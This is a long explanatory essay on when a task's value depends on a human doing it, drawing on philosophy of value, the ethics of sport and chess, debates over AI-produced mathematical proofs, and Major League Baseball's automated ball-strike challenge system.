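# Tasks Whose Value Depends on a Human Doing Them, and How AI Should Treat Them

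## What is lost when a machine does the same task equally well

The value of a task can depend on who does it as well as on the result. Most people do not care whether a person or a program adds up their phone bill, but many would care if a program wrote their wedding speech or sentenced their brother to prison. Some would still care even if the program did the job flawlessly. Philosophers have long discussed how a thing's value can depend on its history. Economists took up the question more recently, when they began to ask what paid work would remain for people if machines could do everything.

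Edwin Votey built the first Pianola in his Detroit workshop in early 1895, and buyers could get one by the autumn of 1898, according to the Pianola Institute's *Pianola History*. It was a cabinet that stood in front of an ordinary piano and pressed the keys with felt-tipped fingers, following holes in a paper roll. More than a century later, hotels, bars and restaurants still pay pianists to play background music. *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, an optimistic essay about jobs from the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organisation, starts from this fact.

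The machine of the 1890s was a poor substitute for a pianist, though. Its rolls held the notes but no phrasing or changes of loudness, so a person had to supply those with pedals and levers. The German Welte-Mignon, which its makers showed in Leipzig in 1904 and launched there the next year, came closer. It replayed a particular pianist's tempo, phrasing, dynamics and pedalling on a real piano. The Pianola Institute's *Reproducing Pianos* describes a roll that Carl Reinecke, a friend of Schumann, recorded for it at the age of 80, which preserves the unevenness of an old man's playing. The mechanism lost some detail in dense passages, but from about 1905 a hotel could have had something close to a famous pianist's performance every night with no pianist present.

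EIG counts more than 200,000 working musicians and composers in the United States, more than at any time since 1850. A reader replied beneath the essay that the population has grown about four and a half times since 1900 and the number of musicians only two and a half times, so there are roughly half as many per head. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Musicians and Singers* puts the number of jobs at 169,800 in 2024, 47% of them self-employed, and projects 1% growth over ten years. Cinema musicians lost their work when films gained sound. Demand for live players has therefore survived, but it is smaller relative to the population. The totals don't show whether it survived because people value a human player or because a pianist in a bar can do things a paper roll can't, such as take requests and play more softly when the room goes quiet.

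### The identical-result test

One test sets such differences aside by supposing that a machine delivers exactly the same result as a person, at the same price, and asking what is missing. "Result" here means everything about the product or service except who supplied it, such as the notes and their timing, the wording of a verdict, or the dose in a syringe. Outcome value is the worth of that result, and process value is the worth of how the work came about or who did it. Since the test holds the outcome fixed, any remaining loss must be a loss of process value.

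For many tasks, nothing is lost. A correct tax return is as good from a program as from an accountant. Someone who misses talking with the accountant has lost a separate service that used to come with the tax return.

Sometimes the customer loses something enjoyable. In 2008, a supposed Picasso that had sold for $2 million turned out to be a forgery. According to EIG, it was a perfect visual replica, but its owner was still unhappy. Presumably this was partly because the resale price fell, but it fell only because other buyers care who painted the picture.

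A person may lose something that others owed them, rather than something they enjoyed. A defendant who receives from a program the same sentence and written reasons that a judge would have given might still complain that a human being should have weighed the case.

In some cases the activity itself disappears when a machine takes over. A motorcycle can cover 42 kilometres faster than any runner, but it has not run a marathon. If a program composes and sends an apology without the offender's knowledge, the offender has not apologised at all. Value of this kind is constitutive, meaning that an activity has it only if a certain condition holds, here that a human performs it. The machine version is therefore a different activity rather than a worse version of the same one. It is easy to claim constitutive value without justifying it. Anyone can define "real" coffee as coffee that a person brewed,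 without showing that the human part matters. Justifying the claim requires explaining what the activity is for and why it no longer serves that purpose when a machine does it.

### Wanting a human and owing someone a human

The economist Daniel Susskind has classified the reasons for leaving tasks to humans in a world where machines outperform people at every economically useful task. He describes a preference limit, where people want a human to do the task, and a moral limit, where they believe a human ought to do it.

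Susskind finds three kinds of reason behind the preference limit. Aesthetic reasons apply when the human origin is part of the beauty. Visitors to the Sistine Chapel admire both the ceiling and the fact that a man painted it, and a hand-tailored suit has some of the same appeal. Achievement reasons apply when people measure a performance against what humans can do, which helps to explain why chess kept its audience after IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world champion in 1997. Empathy reasons apply when someone wants another being to share what they feel. Susskind distinguishes cognitive empathy, which is understanding another's emotional state, from affective empathy, which is feeling it. He thinks machines have made great progress in understanding but none in feeling, and he expects none until someone builds a machine that is in some sense conscious.

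Wanting a human for their empathy depends on the fact that machines don't feel, which could change. If a machine did come to feel, a patient who wanted someone to feel with them would lose that reason to insist on a human, but a visitor to the Sistine Chapel would still have reason to care that a person painted it.

The moral limit has several possible sources. One is the Kantian view that only rational beings can exercise moral judgment, which a machine could at best copy. Another is the view that only a human can be held responsible for the decision. The philosopher John Tasioulas appeals to solidarity between judge and judged, based on their shared rational nature. Other arguments that sound moral are about results, such as the common claim that a human must decide because a human can explain the decision. An explanation is part of what the task delivers, so a machine that explained itself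 equally well would meet the demand. Susskind adds that human experts don't always explain their decisions well, and that a doctor asked enough questions about a diagnosis tends to end up citing instinct.

Susskind concedes that preference and moral conviction are hard to tell apart in practice. It helps to ask whether a person also objects to other people's choices. Someone who likes hand-thrown mugs doesn't mind if a neighbour buys factory ones, but a person who thinks only humans should pass sentence will object to a machine judge even when the defendant is content with it.

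The scheme fits constitutive cases less well, where the task by definition requires a human. Susskind places sport under achievement, as a taste for watching people push their limits. That explains why spectators pay, but not why a motorcycle cannot enter a footrace. When people merely prefer a human's product, a machine's product can win them over by being cheap enough or good enough, and whether the preference survives better machines is an empirical question. A motorcycle cannot become a runner at any price or level of performance. Constitutive value still doesn't guarantee anyone a living, because people can lose interest in marathons.

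### Prizing a thing for its history

A sceptic may answer that this is all confused, because if two paintings are physically identical, neither can be better than the other. This view has a tradition behind it. G. E. Moore, the Cambridge philosopher who did most to shape the modern debate, proposed testing whether something is good in itself by imagining it existing "in absolute isolation" and asking whether its existence would still be good. He later held that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its intrinsic properties. On that view, a genuine Picasso and a physically identical forgery have the same intrinsic value.

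In *Two distinctions in goodness* (1983, reprinted as Korsgaard 1996), the philosopher Christine Korsgaard argued that this way of thinking treats two questions as one. The first is whether we value a thing for its own sake (final value) or as a means to something else (instrumental value). The second is whether its value comes from its own properties, such as being round (intrinsic value), or from its relations to other things, such as being loved (extrinsic value). A thing can therefore have value that is both final and extrinsic. People can prize it for its own sake because of where it has been or who made it.

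The standard example of an object valued for its history is Shelly Kagan's, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002). Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation with a particular pen. An exact copy would write just as well, yet Kagan suggests that the world would be poorer if someone destroyed the original. *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) defends the same general claim, that something can be valuable for its own sake because of its relations to other things. Human authorship is such a relation, between a work and the person who made it, and caring about it is not a mistake just because inspecting the work would not reveal it.

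Tucker makes the best objection in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, where he argues that the favourite examples fail the standards of the philosophers who use them. On a common definition, a thing has final value only if its value does not derive from the value of something else. But Kagan says that the pen matters because of what it helped to bring about, and that matters because freedom for slaves is good. The pen's value therefore derives from the value of something else, so it is not final. A defender might require only that the value not derive *entirely* from elsewhere. Tucker replies that an ordinary knife would then qualify as an end in itself, since its usefulness depends partly on its own shape. He concludes that the pen's value is sentimental.

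Defenders of human work can accept this without giving up much. A replica of the pen would still lack the sentimental value, so replacing the original would still lose something. Tucker's argument changes the explanation of where the value comes from. If a hand-carved chair matters because the carver's skill and attention matter, then a chair that a bored worker knocked together by hand has a weaker claim to that value, even though a human made both.

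### Tasks that stay human for other reasons

People still do many jobs for reasons unrelated to process value. Susskind mentions robots that fold laundry more productively than people do but cost so much that hiring a cleaner makes more sense. That can be true even if nobody feels that machine-folded towels lack anything. People might even keep some tasks through comparative advantage after machines become better at all of them, but that too is a matter of cost.

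This complicates some of the evidence offered for the human touch. EIG describes waiting tables as a job that technology fully automated in 2013, when Chili's introduced tablets for ordering and paying, and notes that 1.9 million waiters still work in the United States. But a tablet does not carry plates or notice that a child has spilled a drink, so most of those jobs are weak evidence that diners want a person. The essay's better evidence is that Olive Garden restaurants offer both a tablet and a waiter who will take the order, and that more expensive restaurants are less likely to use tablets, though even in these cases the waiter may simply be giving better service.

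Nursing shows even more clearly than waiting tables why the test has to apply to tasks and not to occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Registered Nurses* lists duties that include recording medical histories, observing patients, giving medicines, contributing to care plans and offering emotional support. If a program records a patient's history completely and accurately, nothing is lost. But if patients tell a nurse things they would not tell a program, the nurse's record is more complete, and the two have not done the task equally well. A machine that could find a vein for an injection as reliably and gently as a nurse would also leave no obvious gap, and the main obstacle is the difficulty of building one. Comforting a frightened patient is different because the patient may want someone who feels for them, and some people would add that the sick are owed human company whether or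 not they ask for it.

Whether nurses should be human has no single answer, and a nurse's tasks are hard to separate. Checking a drip at three in the morning gives a nurse a reason to be in the room, and the conversation that follows may be what the patient remembers. A hospital that automates only the drip checks could unintentionally remove the comfort of that conversation.

### How researchers look for the loss

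The label experiment is the closest laboratory version of the identical-result test. Researchers show all participants the same poem, picture or piece of advice, tell a random half that a human made it and the other half that an AI did, and compare the ratings. Since both groups rate the same item, any difference in average ratings beyond chance must come from the label.

The main weakness is that a label carries more than one piece of information. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, worked this out for political surveys, where telling people that an imaginary country is a democracy also leads them to assume things about where it is. Their reasoning carries over directly. Let Z be the label, D the belief about who made the item, B a person's other beliefs about it, and Y the rating. Researchers want to know how Y changes with D while B stays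 fixed. Randomising the label reveals this only if

B(Z = human) = B(Z = AI)

for every participant. If "AI" also suggests cheap, hasty or full of errors, the equation fails, and a lower rating may reflect doubts about quality, which is outcome value after all. In that situation, the three researchers warn, the measured effect has no necessary relationship to the one of interest. Only 14% of the scenario-based experiments in their review showed any awareness of the problem.

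They recommend placebo tests, in which researchers ask participants about background features that should be the same under both labels and check that the answers match. One remedy they tried, asking people to consider the scenario in the abstract, did not work. Spelling out background details helped with those details and closely related ones, but not with the rest. Describing a situation in which chance settled the matter worked better. For instance, an experimenter might say that a coin toss decided whether a pianist or a program would record the piece.

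Participants who see work labelled "human" will also infer effort and intention. These are arguably part of what people value in human work, so an experimenter who removes them may remove the thing under study. Price and accuracy are safer to equalise. Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and respond in ways that support it, a problem that *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2021) discusses as experimenter demand effects.

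In surveys of stated preferences, people say what they want. These surveys can cover any task, including ones that no machine yet performs, but respondents have no money at stake. Economists try to do better by using real money to measure willingness to pay, the most a person would give for something. In one common procedure, the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak lottery, a participant names a maximum price and the experimenter draws a price at random. If the drawn price is at or below the maximum, the participant must buy at the drawn price; otherwise there is no sale. Suppose a concert ticket is worth $30 to you. If you say $40, you may have to buy it at $35. If you say $20, you may miss it at $25. It is best to name your true value because your answer affects whether you buy but not the price you pay.

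People tend to overstate what they would pay when no real money is involved. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, pooled 77 studies and found that hypothetical answers exceed real ones by 21% on average, and by more for expensive and specialty goods. Handmade goods are often both. Reducing every survey answer by the same percentage would not correct the gap between what people say they will pay for the human version and for the machine version, because they may overstate one more than the other. If a handmade bowl and a factory bowl are each worth $40 to a buyer, who overstates the first by 30% and the second by 10%, the survey will show an $8 premium for the handmade bowl that the buyer would not actually pay. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects*, argues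 more generally that the usual measures of hypothetical bias do not capture the biases that matter in most modern experiments.

Incentivised methods apply to fewer tasks because they need a finished product that the experimenter can sell, such as a bowl or a concert ticket. Criminal sentences cannot be sold this way, and even if they could, bids would depend on how much money people have. A poor defendant might be able to bid only a few dollars for a human judge, but that would not show that a human judge mattered less to him or that the court owed him one any less.

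## Sport, chess and mathematics, where achievement is the point

Philosophers have worked out the purpose of sport, and so whether it needs a human performer, more fully than they have for any other activity. The starting point is *The Grasshopper* (1978), in which Bernard Suits set out to define games, though Wittgenstein had suggested that nobody could.

### What makes a race a race

Suits found four elements in playing a game. Players pursue a goal that can be described without mentioning the game, and they use only permitted means. The rules forbid more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones, and players accept these rules for the sake of the activity they make possible. Suits's short definition of playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

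The goal in a marathon is to cross a line 42 kilometres away before anyone else, and the rules require runners to get there on foot along a marked course. Taxis and short cuts would be much faster, but runners accept the ban on them because without it there would be no race. So a car cannot win a marathon, and neither can a person who skips most of the course. Rosie Ruiz crossed the finish line of the 1980 Boston Marathon ahead of every other woman after joining the course near the end, and the organisers took her title away eight days later.

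This explains why a car is excluded, but the definition does not mention humans. A two-legged robot that ran the whole course would not break a rule against wheels. Its attitude would perhaps fall short, since present robots don't accept rules for the sake of anything, but race officials don't examine attitudes. A teenager who runs only because her parents made her enter still gets a finishing time. Excluding the robot requires a further reason, about why it matters that a race is hard and for whom it is hard.

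Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015) defines an achievement as a difficult process that leads to a product, which the person competently brings about. For Bradford, difficulty is a matter of effort, and competence means understanding well enough how one's actions lead to the result, which rules out flukes. The product itself can be worthless. A tourist who takes the cable car reaches the same summit as a climber, but the climber's achievement lies in the hard and skilful use of will and reason on the way up.

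How much effort something takes depends on who is doing it. A four-minute mile is beyond almost every human but easy for a motorcycle, so the time is meaningful only when compared with those of performers who have roughly the same limits. Boxing groups competitors by weight, masters athletics by age and the Paralympics by impairment. All these competitors are human, and a spectator who has ever run hard has some idea of the effort a race takes.

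### The argument against machine entrants

Suits and Bradford together supply the materials for an argument:

1. The point of a human contest is to find out and show what people can achieve by their own effort within human limits.
2. A result shows this only if the entrant worked within those limits and produced the performance.
3. A machine does not work within those limits.
4. A machine's result therefore does not show what the contest exists to show, and a machine that takes first place obscures what the human results would have shown.
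5. So letting machines in defeats the point of the contest, however well they perform.

People also hold and enter contests for reasons other than achievement. Promoters stage races to make money, and many amateurs run for their health or to spend time with others. These purposes usually depend on a real contest, but professional wrestling sells tickets to matches with scripted results. A promoter who wanted only revenue might do well with robot competitors.

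The claim that machines don't share human limits could also become false. A robot might tire as a human does, get injured as often, need years of training and never be able to beat the best human times. If its builders were free to choose those limits, its finishing time would mostly reflect their choice. But if they had no choice, and the robot tries hard and suffers for it, the argument from difficulty gives no reason to exclude it. Organisers could still exclude it because spectators want to watch humans, but that is a preference, closer to the rule that Olympic teams may field only their own citizens.

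Suppose a robot passes for human, wins an Olympic running final and is never found out. The runner-up is denied a gold medal, and millions of people falsely believe that a human has run that fast. These harms don't depend on the spectators being disappointed, since they enjoy the race just as much. A separate robot league avoids both harms because it measures what engineers can build and nobody mistakes its results for human ones.

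A chess player who secretly receives moves from a chess engine is a harder case, because a human still sits at the board and moves the pieces. But chess permits players to choose moves only by their own thinking, and this player has not done that. On Suits's view, a cheat has stopped playing the game and so cannot win it. The player therefore has to choose the moves, and being present is not enough. Engines are still allowed in preparation. Grandmasters study openings with them for months and may play a long series of engine-approved moves from memory, which is legal because they remember the moves unaided. A chatbot that supplied a move during a rated game would be doing the part the player has to do, whereas a camera that calls a tennis ball out does not interfere with the players' task.

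Chess also bans outside help during play. Under the laws that FIDE, the international federation, brought into force in January 2023, players may not use notes, advice or a second board. A player caught carrying an unapproved electronic device loses the game, and the arbiter may search clothes and bags in private. In 2019 the grandmaster Igors Rausis admitted using a phone in the toilet during a tournament in Strasbourg. FIDE banned him for six years and took away his title.

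### Whether the bar is only a convention

People made these rules and could change them. World Athletics allows road runners a shoe with a sole up to 40 millimetres thick and one stiff plate inside it, but the limit could have been 45. The International Correspondence Chess Federation, whose players have days to think about each move, lets them use engines. Since using an engine is legal in one kind of chess and cheating in another, the ban on machines may look like a local custom.

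The objection is right that the exact boundary is arbitrary. Shoes, poles and swimsuits all help, and officials have to decide how much help is too much. Still, some rules are less arbitrary than others. Chess would probably survive a change in how the bishop moves, and players would soon enjoy the new version. But if engines could advise everyone during a world championship match, the match would instead test how well the players work with software. Correspondence players have accepted that change, and their game is now largely a test of research and of judgment about when to trust the machine. People are free to choose which ability to test, but if they choose unaided calculation, engine help spoils the test whether or not the rules allow it.

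### Chess after Deep Blue

Before Deep Blue beat him in 1997, Garry Kasparov had reason to wonder whether anyone would sponsor or watch a world championship if the best player was a machine. For a while he promoted a compromise, teams of one human and one computer, but it lost its appeal as engines improved and the human had less to add. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned by playing against itself, beat the strongest existing engine in a 100-game match without losing a game.

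Ordinary human chess did better than the compromise. In December 2022 the website Chess.com passed 100 million registered accounts, and the New York Times compared the game's popularity to that of 1972, when Bobby Fischer played Boris Spassky. Ding Liren and Gukesh Dommaraju played their 2024 world championship match for a prize fund of $2.5 million. That year the International Computer Games Association held its last World Computer Chess Championship, 50 years after the first. Engines still play each other online in the Top Chess Engine Championship, and strong players study the games for ideas, but the audience for machine chess is interested mainly in the moves.

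Not every account is an active player, and the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* both brought people to chess around 2020. Engines probably helped too. A viewer who could never follow a grandmaster's reasoning can now watch a bar that shows who is winning, and see when a tired player misses a move the computer has found. The record since 1997 refutes the prediction that people would stop caring about chess once a computer played it better, though it does not prove that a game is unharmed when machines surpass humans at it.

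*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) connects this with the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's distinction between the aim of a game, which is winning, and the purpose of playing it. Playing Go well can be an achievement even for someone who loses. More than 1.1 million people applied to run the 2026 London Marathon, nearly all of them with no prospect of winning. Elite runners were already faster than they were, so they lose nothing more if a machine is faster too.

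### Robots on the road

In April 2025, 21 humanoid robots started a half-marathon in Beijing alongside about 12,000 people, separated from them by a barrier. The fastest robot, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours 40 minutes and needed several battery changes, while the men's winner took just over an hour. A year later, a robot from the phone maker Honor covered the distance in 50 minutes 26 seconds, about six minutes faster than any human has run it. The robots were ranked separately, so their times did not affect the human results.

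The crowds at these events are poor evidence of how much people want to watch robots run, since roadside spectators could have come for the human runners, the robots or both. The World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing in August 2025, are more informative because spectators paid 128 to 580 yuan (roughly $18 to $81) to see only machines. The winner of the 1,500 metres took more than six and a half minutes, and robots often fell over. People will evidently pay to see that once, but two seasons are too few to show whether they will keep paying when the robots stop falling.

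### Mathematics, where the goal has value of its own

Crossing a finish line has no value to anyone outside the race, but other people can use a proof whoever found it. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The equations describe how fluids flow, and the AI proved that a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point at which the solution breaks down. The work took 88 hours and about 130 billion tokens, the fragments of text a model processes, according to the Korean news report *"AI 수학풀이, 인류 지적활동 위협"⋯필즈상 25인의 경고* (Hong, 2026). Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working on related equations, called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment".

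Cheating affects mathematics and sport differently. If a mathematician secretly took a proof from a machine and published it under her own name, she would be claiming false credit, but the theorem would still be proved. Ruiz's win had no such remaining value once the Boston Marathon's organisers disqualified her.

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Terence Tao published a declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that he and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had signed. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but object to companies using such problems as a benchmark. They write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified for years until a student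 could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that companies producing true-or-false answers ever faster will leave no time for that work, and that ideas will go undeveloped if no mathematician is willing to take them up. Levent Doğan notes in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), on the mathematicians' blog Proofs and Prompts, that more than 7,200 people had signed by 16 September.

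The medallists argue that proofs used to bring understanding and may now stop doing so, much as a patient may lose a conversation when a hospital automates the drip checks. This differs from the argument about races, because the medallists don't claim that a theorem is void unless a human proves it. De Toffoli and Duede distinguish a logical proof, which a computer can check step by step without anybody grasping it, from an intelligible proof, which gives people ideas that they can explain to each other and use elsewhere. They explain that in the past nobody could produce an enormously complicated logical proof without first grasping some of the ideas behind it, but AI can. OpenAI released a machine-checked proof together with a manuscript for human readers, and De Toffoli and Duede doubt that the manuscript has yet given mathematicians the understanding they want.

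If understanding is the goal, people have to do part of mathematics themselves, because a machine cannot understand a theorem for them any more than it can get fit for them. But it might explain the theorem to them. An AI that wrote proofs as illuminating as the best human ones would resolve much of the medallists' complaint, but not their worry about how students learn.

Some understanding seems to come only from trying. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, recalls attempting Fermat's Last Theorem at about age 11. He began with the case of cubes and wrote out the gaps between successive cubes, then the gaps between those gaps. He proved nothing about Fermat, but he discovered a pattern that made later lessons on polynomials much clearer. He didn't know that Euler had settled the case of cubes more than 200 years before. The existing proof didn't spoil the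 exercise, and a machine's proof wouldn't have spoiled it either. But an earlier solution does remove the chance to be first, and with it much of a professional's reason to spend years on the problem.

Mathematics is worse off than running, because robots and people can hold separate races but a problem can be solved for the first time only once. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI posted proofs of a 1979 conjecture in the theory of computation within hours of each other in November 2026. No human can now be the first to prove it. Marathon organisers can also refuse entry to robots, whereas the Association for Human Mathematics could only protest after OpenAI released a large collection of manuscripts in October. Its *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) said that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done".

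Gowers agreed with much of the declaration but would not sign it. He argues that some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, while others have the opposite priorities, and that neither temperament is wrong. If he is right, solving problems is more than a proxy for understanding to many mathematicians, and their loss if AI does the solving is closer to an athlete's.

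### Why not reserve some problems for people?

Some mathematicians have proposed keeping certain problems off limits to AI, which would create something like a human league. András Juhász of Oxford argues against the idea in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He imagines cancer researchers who could find a cure in weeks with AI but decline because they value running experiments, and a coachman, threatened by the first cars, who insists that the real goal of travel was always the scenery. He argues that if the reserved problems don't matter to the public, it is hard to say why the public should pay people to work on them, and if they do matter, reserving them does harm.

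The cancer comparison is decisive where people urgently need the answer. It is weaker for a question whose applications, if any, are decades away, since a delay may do little harm. Juhász's own examples of useful mathematics are dynamics, partial differential equations and topological data analysis. These are bodies of theory rather than answers to famous questions, which fits the medallists' view of where the value lies. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, goes further, arguing that usefulness and understanding are inseparable because people who lack understanding cannot work out what they need to ask.

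Juhász has a good answer to this. People can also study and generalise a readable machine proof, and he adds that most solved problems lead to deeper ones. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind who wrote the other reply in Proofs and Prompts, points out that human mathematics never met the standard of full understanding. Mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they don't fully understand, and the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, which no one person can fully absorb.

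Banning machines does much more harm in mathematics than in sport, because excluding AI from a problem may deprive everyone of a solution they need. Nobody loses anything they need when a robot is kept out of a marathon. Juhász accepts that people can still value a human proof as a human achievement, as they value handmade goods. That is a reason for people to keep writing proofs, but it doesn't entitle anyone to stop AI from producing them.

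### Who gets the credit

The achievement argument has more force when it comes to credit. In June 2026, before the Navier–Stokes announcement, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026) stated that credit and responsibility belong to humans, not to automated systems. Under the declaration, authors should disclose their tools and are solely responsible for the correctness of what they publish. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed this position.

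Responsibility is easier to defend than credit, since someone has to answer for mistakes. A person who gives an AI a problem and finds a proof the next morning has done nothing difficult, and on Bradford's account has achieved very little. Alper and colleagues appeal instead to the collective human labour behind a result, including the work of everyone whose papers the model learned from. But mathematicians normally cite only the work a proof directly relies on. For this reason Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, expects human credit to shrink as machine proofs become more common, even if AI developers have the best intentions.

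The Navier–Stokes case quickly became a quarrel between people, and neither side is complaining that a machine did the mathematics. Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released related results, also obtained with AI, just before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the problem after word of their work got out and imitated an approach they had developed over months. OpenAI denies having had access to his work.

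Committees also use credit for papers to judge people, but it is becoming a poor measure of ability. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Matthew Baker (2026) reports that the journal boards he sits on are coming to agree that they should judge the mathematics, not AI's share in it. That suits readers, but it means hiring committees can't infer much about an author's ability from a publication. In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) proposes subtracting from a paper's human credit everything that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if the author did it by hand. The same rule would give runners no credit, because a motorcycle can cover any distance they can. The rule makes sense only as a measure of what a paper adds to knowledge. A student who spends a month proving something that a model could prove in a minute has added nothing by that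 measure, but has still achieved something in Bradford's sense.

In *If math is more than proof*, Grant Sanderson (2026) proposes giving "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit that new proofs used to earn. This would reward what the medallists say they value, but such explanations are evidence of a person's understanding only while AI cannot write them equally well. After that, a department that wanted to know what a candidate understood would have to question her in person, without access to AI.

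## Referees in sport and peer reviewers in science

A referee does not compete, so the argument for keeping machines out of a race does not by itself justify keeping them out of officiating. Much of an official's work is establishing facts, such as whether a ball landed in or out. Officials also apply standards. Under the laws of football, a tackle is reckless if the player disregards the danger to an opponent, and no instrument measures that disregard. Officials manage people too, for example by calming two players before a scuffle becomes a fight.

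Measurement is the easiest of these to automate. If a camera judges a line as accurately as a person does, players and spectators get the same match. Cameras can also record a tackle's speed and point of contact, but deciding whether it was reckless takes judgment. A program trained on thousands of past rulings might make that decision more consistently than a tired referee. Any remaining objection would then be about who is entitled to judge, as it is in court, though much less is at stake in sport. Managing people seems the hardest to automate, since players calm down partly because the referee is a person who can lose patience with them.

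The tasks also affect one another. Arguments about balls and strikes led to 110 of the 174 ejections in Major League Baseball in 2025, so more accurate measurement would leave umpires with fewer angry people to manage.

### Final but not infallible

Some baseball fans hold that umpires' mistakes are part of the game because the rules make the umpire's decision final. *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) retells an old joke in which three umpires explain how they make calls. The first calls them as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothin' until I call 'em."

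The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explains what is wrong with the third umpire's view in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He imagines players who keep score themselves and then appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. Disputes end quickly, but the scoring rule has not changed, and the scorer has a duty to apply it. If he records a run when the batsman never moved, the run counts, but recording it was still a mistake. Hart contrasts this with "scorer's discretion", a game whose only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses, so the scorer cannot make a mistake.

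In baseball and cricket, players and spectators can apply the rules for themselves and see when an official has got one wrong, so neither is a game of scorer's discretion. The umpire has the last word because disputes have to end, which is no reason to protect his errors from correction. Hart allowed for appeals to a higher authority, but observed that they must stop somewhere, with fallible human beings. A camera system can now make the final decision instead. It is also fallible, though the maker of Hawk-Eye reports an average error of only 3.6 millimetres in tennis.

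Baseball complicates the argument because umpires don't call the strike zone as it is written. The rulebook defines it as a three-dimensional box above home plate, from just below the batter's knee to the midpoint between his shoulders and the top of his trousers. A curveball that clips the front of the box on its way down is a strike under that definition, but umpires usually call it a ball. Because they all depart from the text in the same way, with the players' approval, they are following an unwritten rule rather than exercising scorer's discretion, and any one of them can still get that rule wrong. MLB therefore had to choose which rule to enforce before it could automate the strike zone.

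### How a baseball challenge works

A pitcher throws the ball past an opposing batter to a catcher. If the batter does not swing, the umpire behind the catcher calls a strike when the ball has passed through the strike zone and a ball when it has not. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let him walk to first base. MLB introduced its Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) challenge system for these calls in the 2026 season, under rules that MLB (2025) had announced the previous September:

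1. The umpire calls every pitch at which the batter does not swing.
2. The batter, pitcher or catcher may appeal by immediately tapping his cap or helmet. Managers may not appeal, and nobody may help the player decide.
3. Twelve cameras around the field have tracked the ball. A computer compares its path with a flat rectangle 17 inches wide, which stands at the middle of home plate. The top is at 53.5% of the batter's height and the bottom at 27%, so for a six-foot batter the zone runs from about 19 to 39 inches above the ground. If any part of the ball touches the rectangle, the pitch is a strike.
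4. The scoreboard shows an animation of the pitch, and the computer's result stands. The whole process takes about 15 seconds.
5. Each team starts with two challenges, keeps those it wins and loses those it gets wrong. A team that has none left at the start of an extra inning receives one.

The percentages in the third step come from experiments, not from the rulebook. Wang and colleagues report that MLB tried upper limits between 51% and 56% of the batter's height, hoping that batters would hit the ball more often, because fans want more action. The league used height because its cameras could not reliably measure a zone that depended on the batter's stance. It also asked umpires which pitches they would never call strikes, and moved the rectangle back from the front of the plate to match. So people chose the standard, partly for entertainment and partly to keep the game familiar, and the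 machine only measures whether a pitch meets it.

### Why 54% is not the umpires' error rate

Players made 10,557 challenges in the 2026 regular season, about 4.35 a game, and won 5,686, or 54%. Catchers succeeded 59% of the time, batters 49% and pitchers 40%, according to the Associated Press's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). Catchers have the best view of the pitch, and some teams told their pitchers never to challenge.

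The 54% covers only the calls that a player thought were wrong and worth the risk of appealing. When the league tried the system in spring training in 2025, players challenged just 2.6% of called pitches, or 4.1 a game, which implies about 158 calls per game. Wang and colleagues cite Umpire Scorecards, a website that rates umpires from tracking data, which found that individual umpires got between 91% and 96% of calls right in 2025. At those rates, an umpire would make between 6 and 14 mistakes a game. Successful challenges corrected an average of 2.3 a game in 2026. Most mistakes therefore probably stood, though the comparison is rough because the figures come from different seasons and slightly different strike zones.

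*Challenge or Pass?* (2026), a study of when players should appeal, gives one example. In the first inning of a game against the Dodgers, Starling Marte of the Kansas City Royals took a called third strike with two out and two runners on base. Public tracking data put the pitch outside the zone. His team had both its challenges left, but he did not use one, and the inning ended. The 54% excludes that mistake and every other wrong call that nobody challenged.

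### Challenges against full automation

MLB also tested full automation, in which the system called every pitch and the umpire heard the result through an earpiece. For the first part of the 2024 season, Triple-A, the highest level of the minor leagues, used full automation in the first three games of each series and challenges in the other three (NBC Sports Bay Area, *MLB to use ABS challenge system for remainder of Triple-A season*, 2024). The same two teams therefore played under both systems within days of each other and could compare them from experience rather than imagination. From 25 June the league used only challenges.

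MLB asked players, coaches and fans what they preferred:

| Group and date | Challenges | Human umpires only | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple-A players and coaches, May 2023 | 60% | 24% | 16% |
| Players and coaches, 2024 | 54% | 38% | 8% |
| Fans, 2024 | 47% | 30% | 23% |
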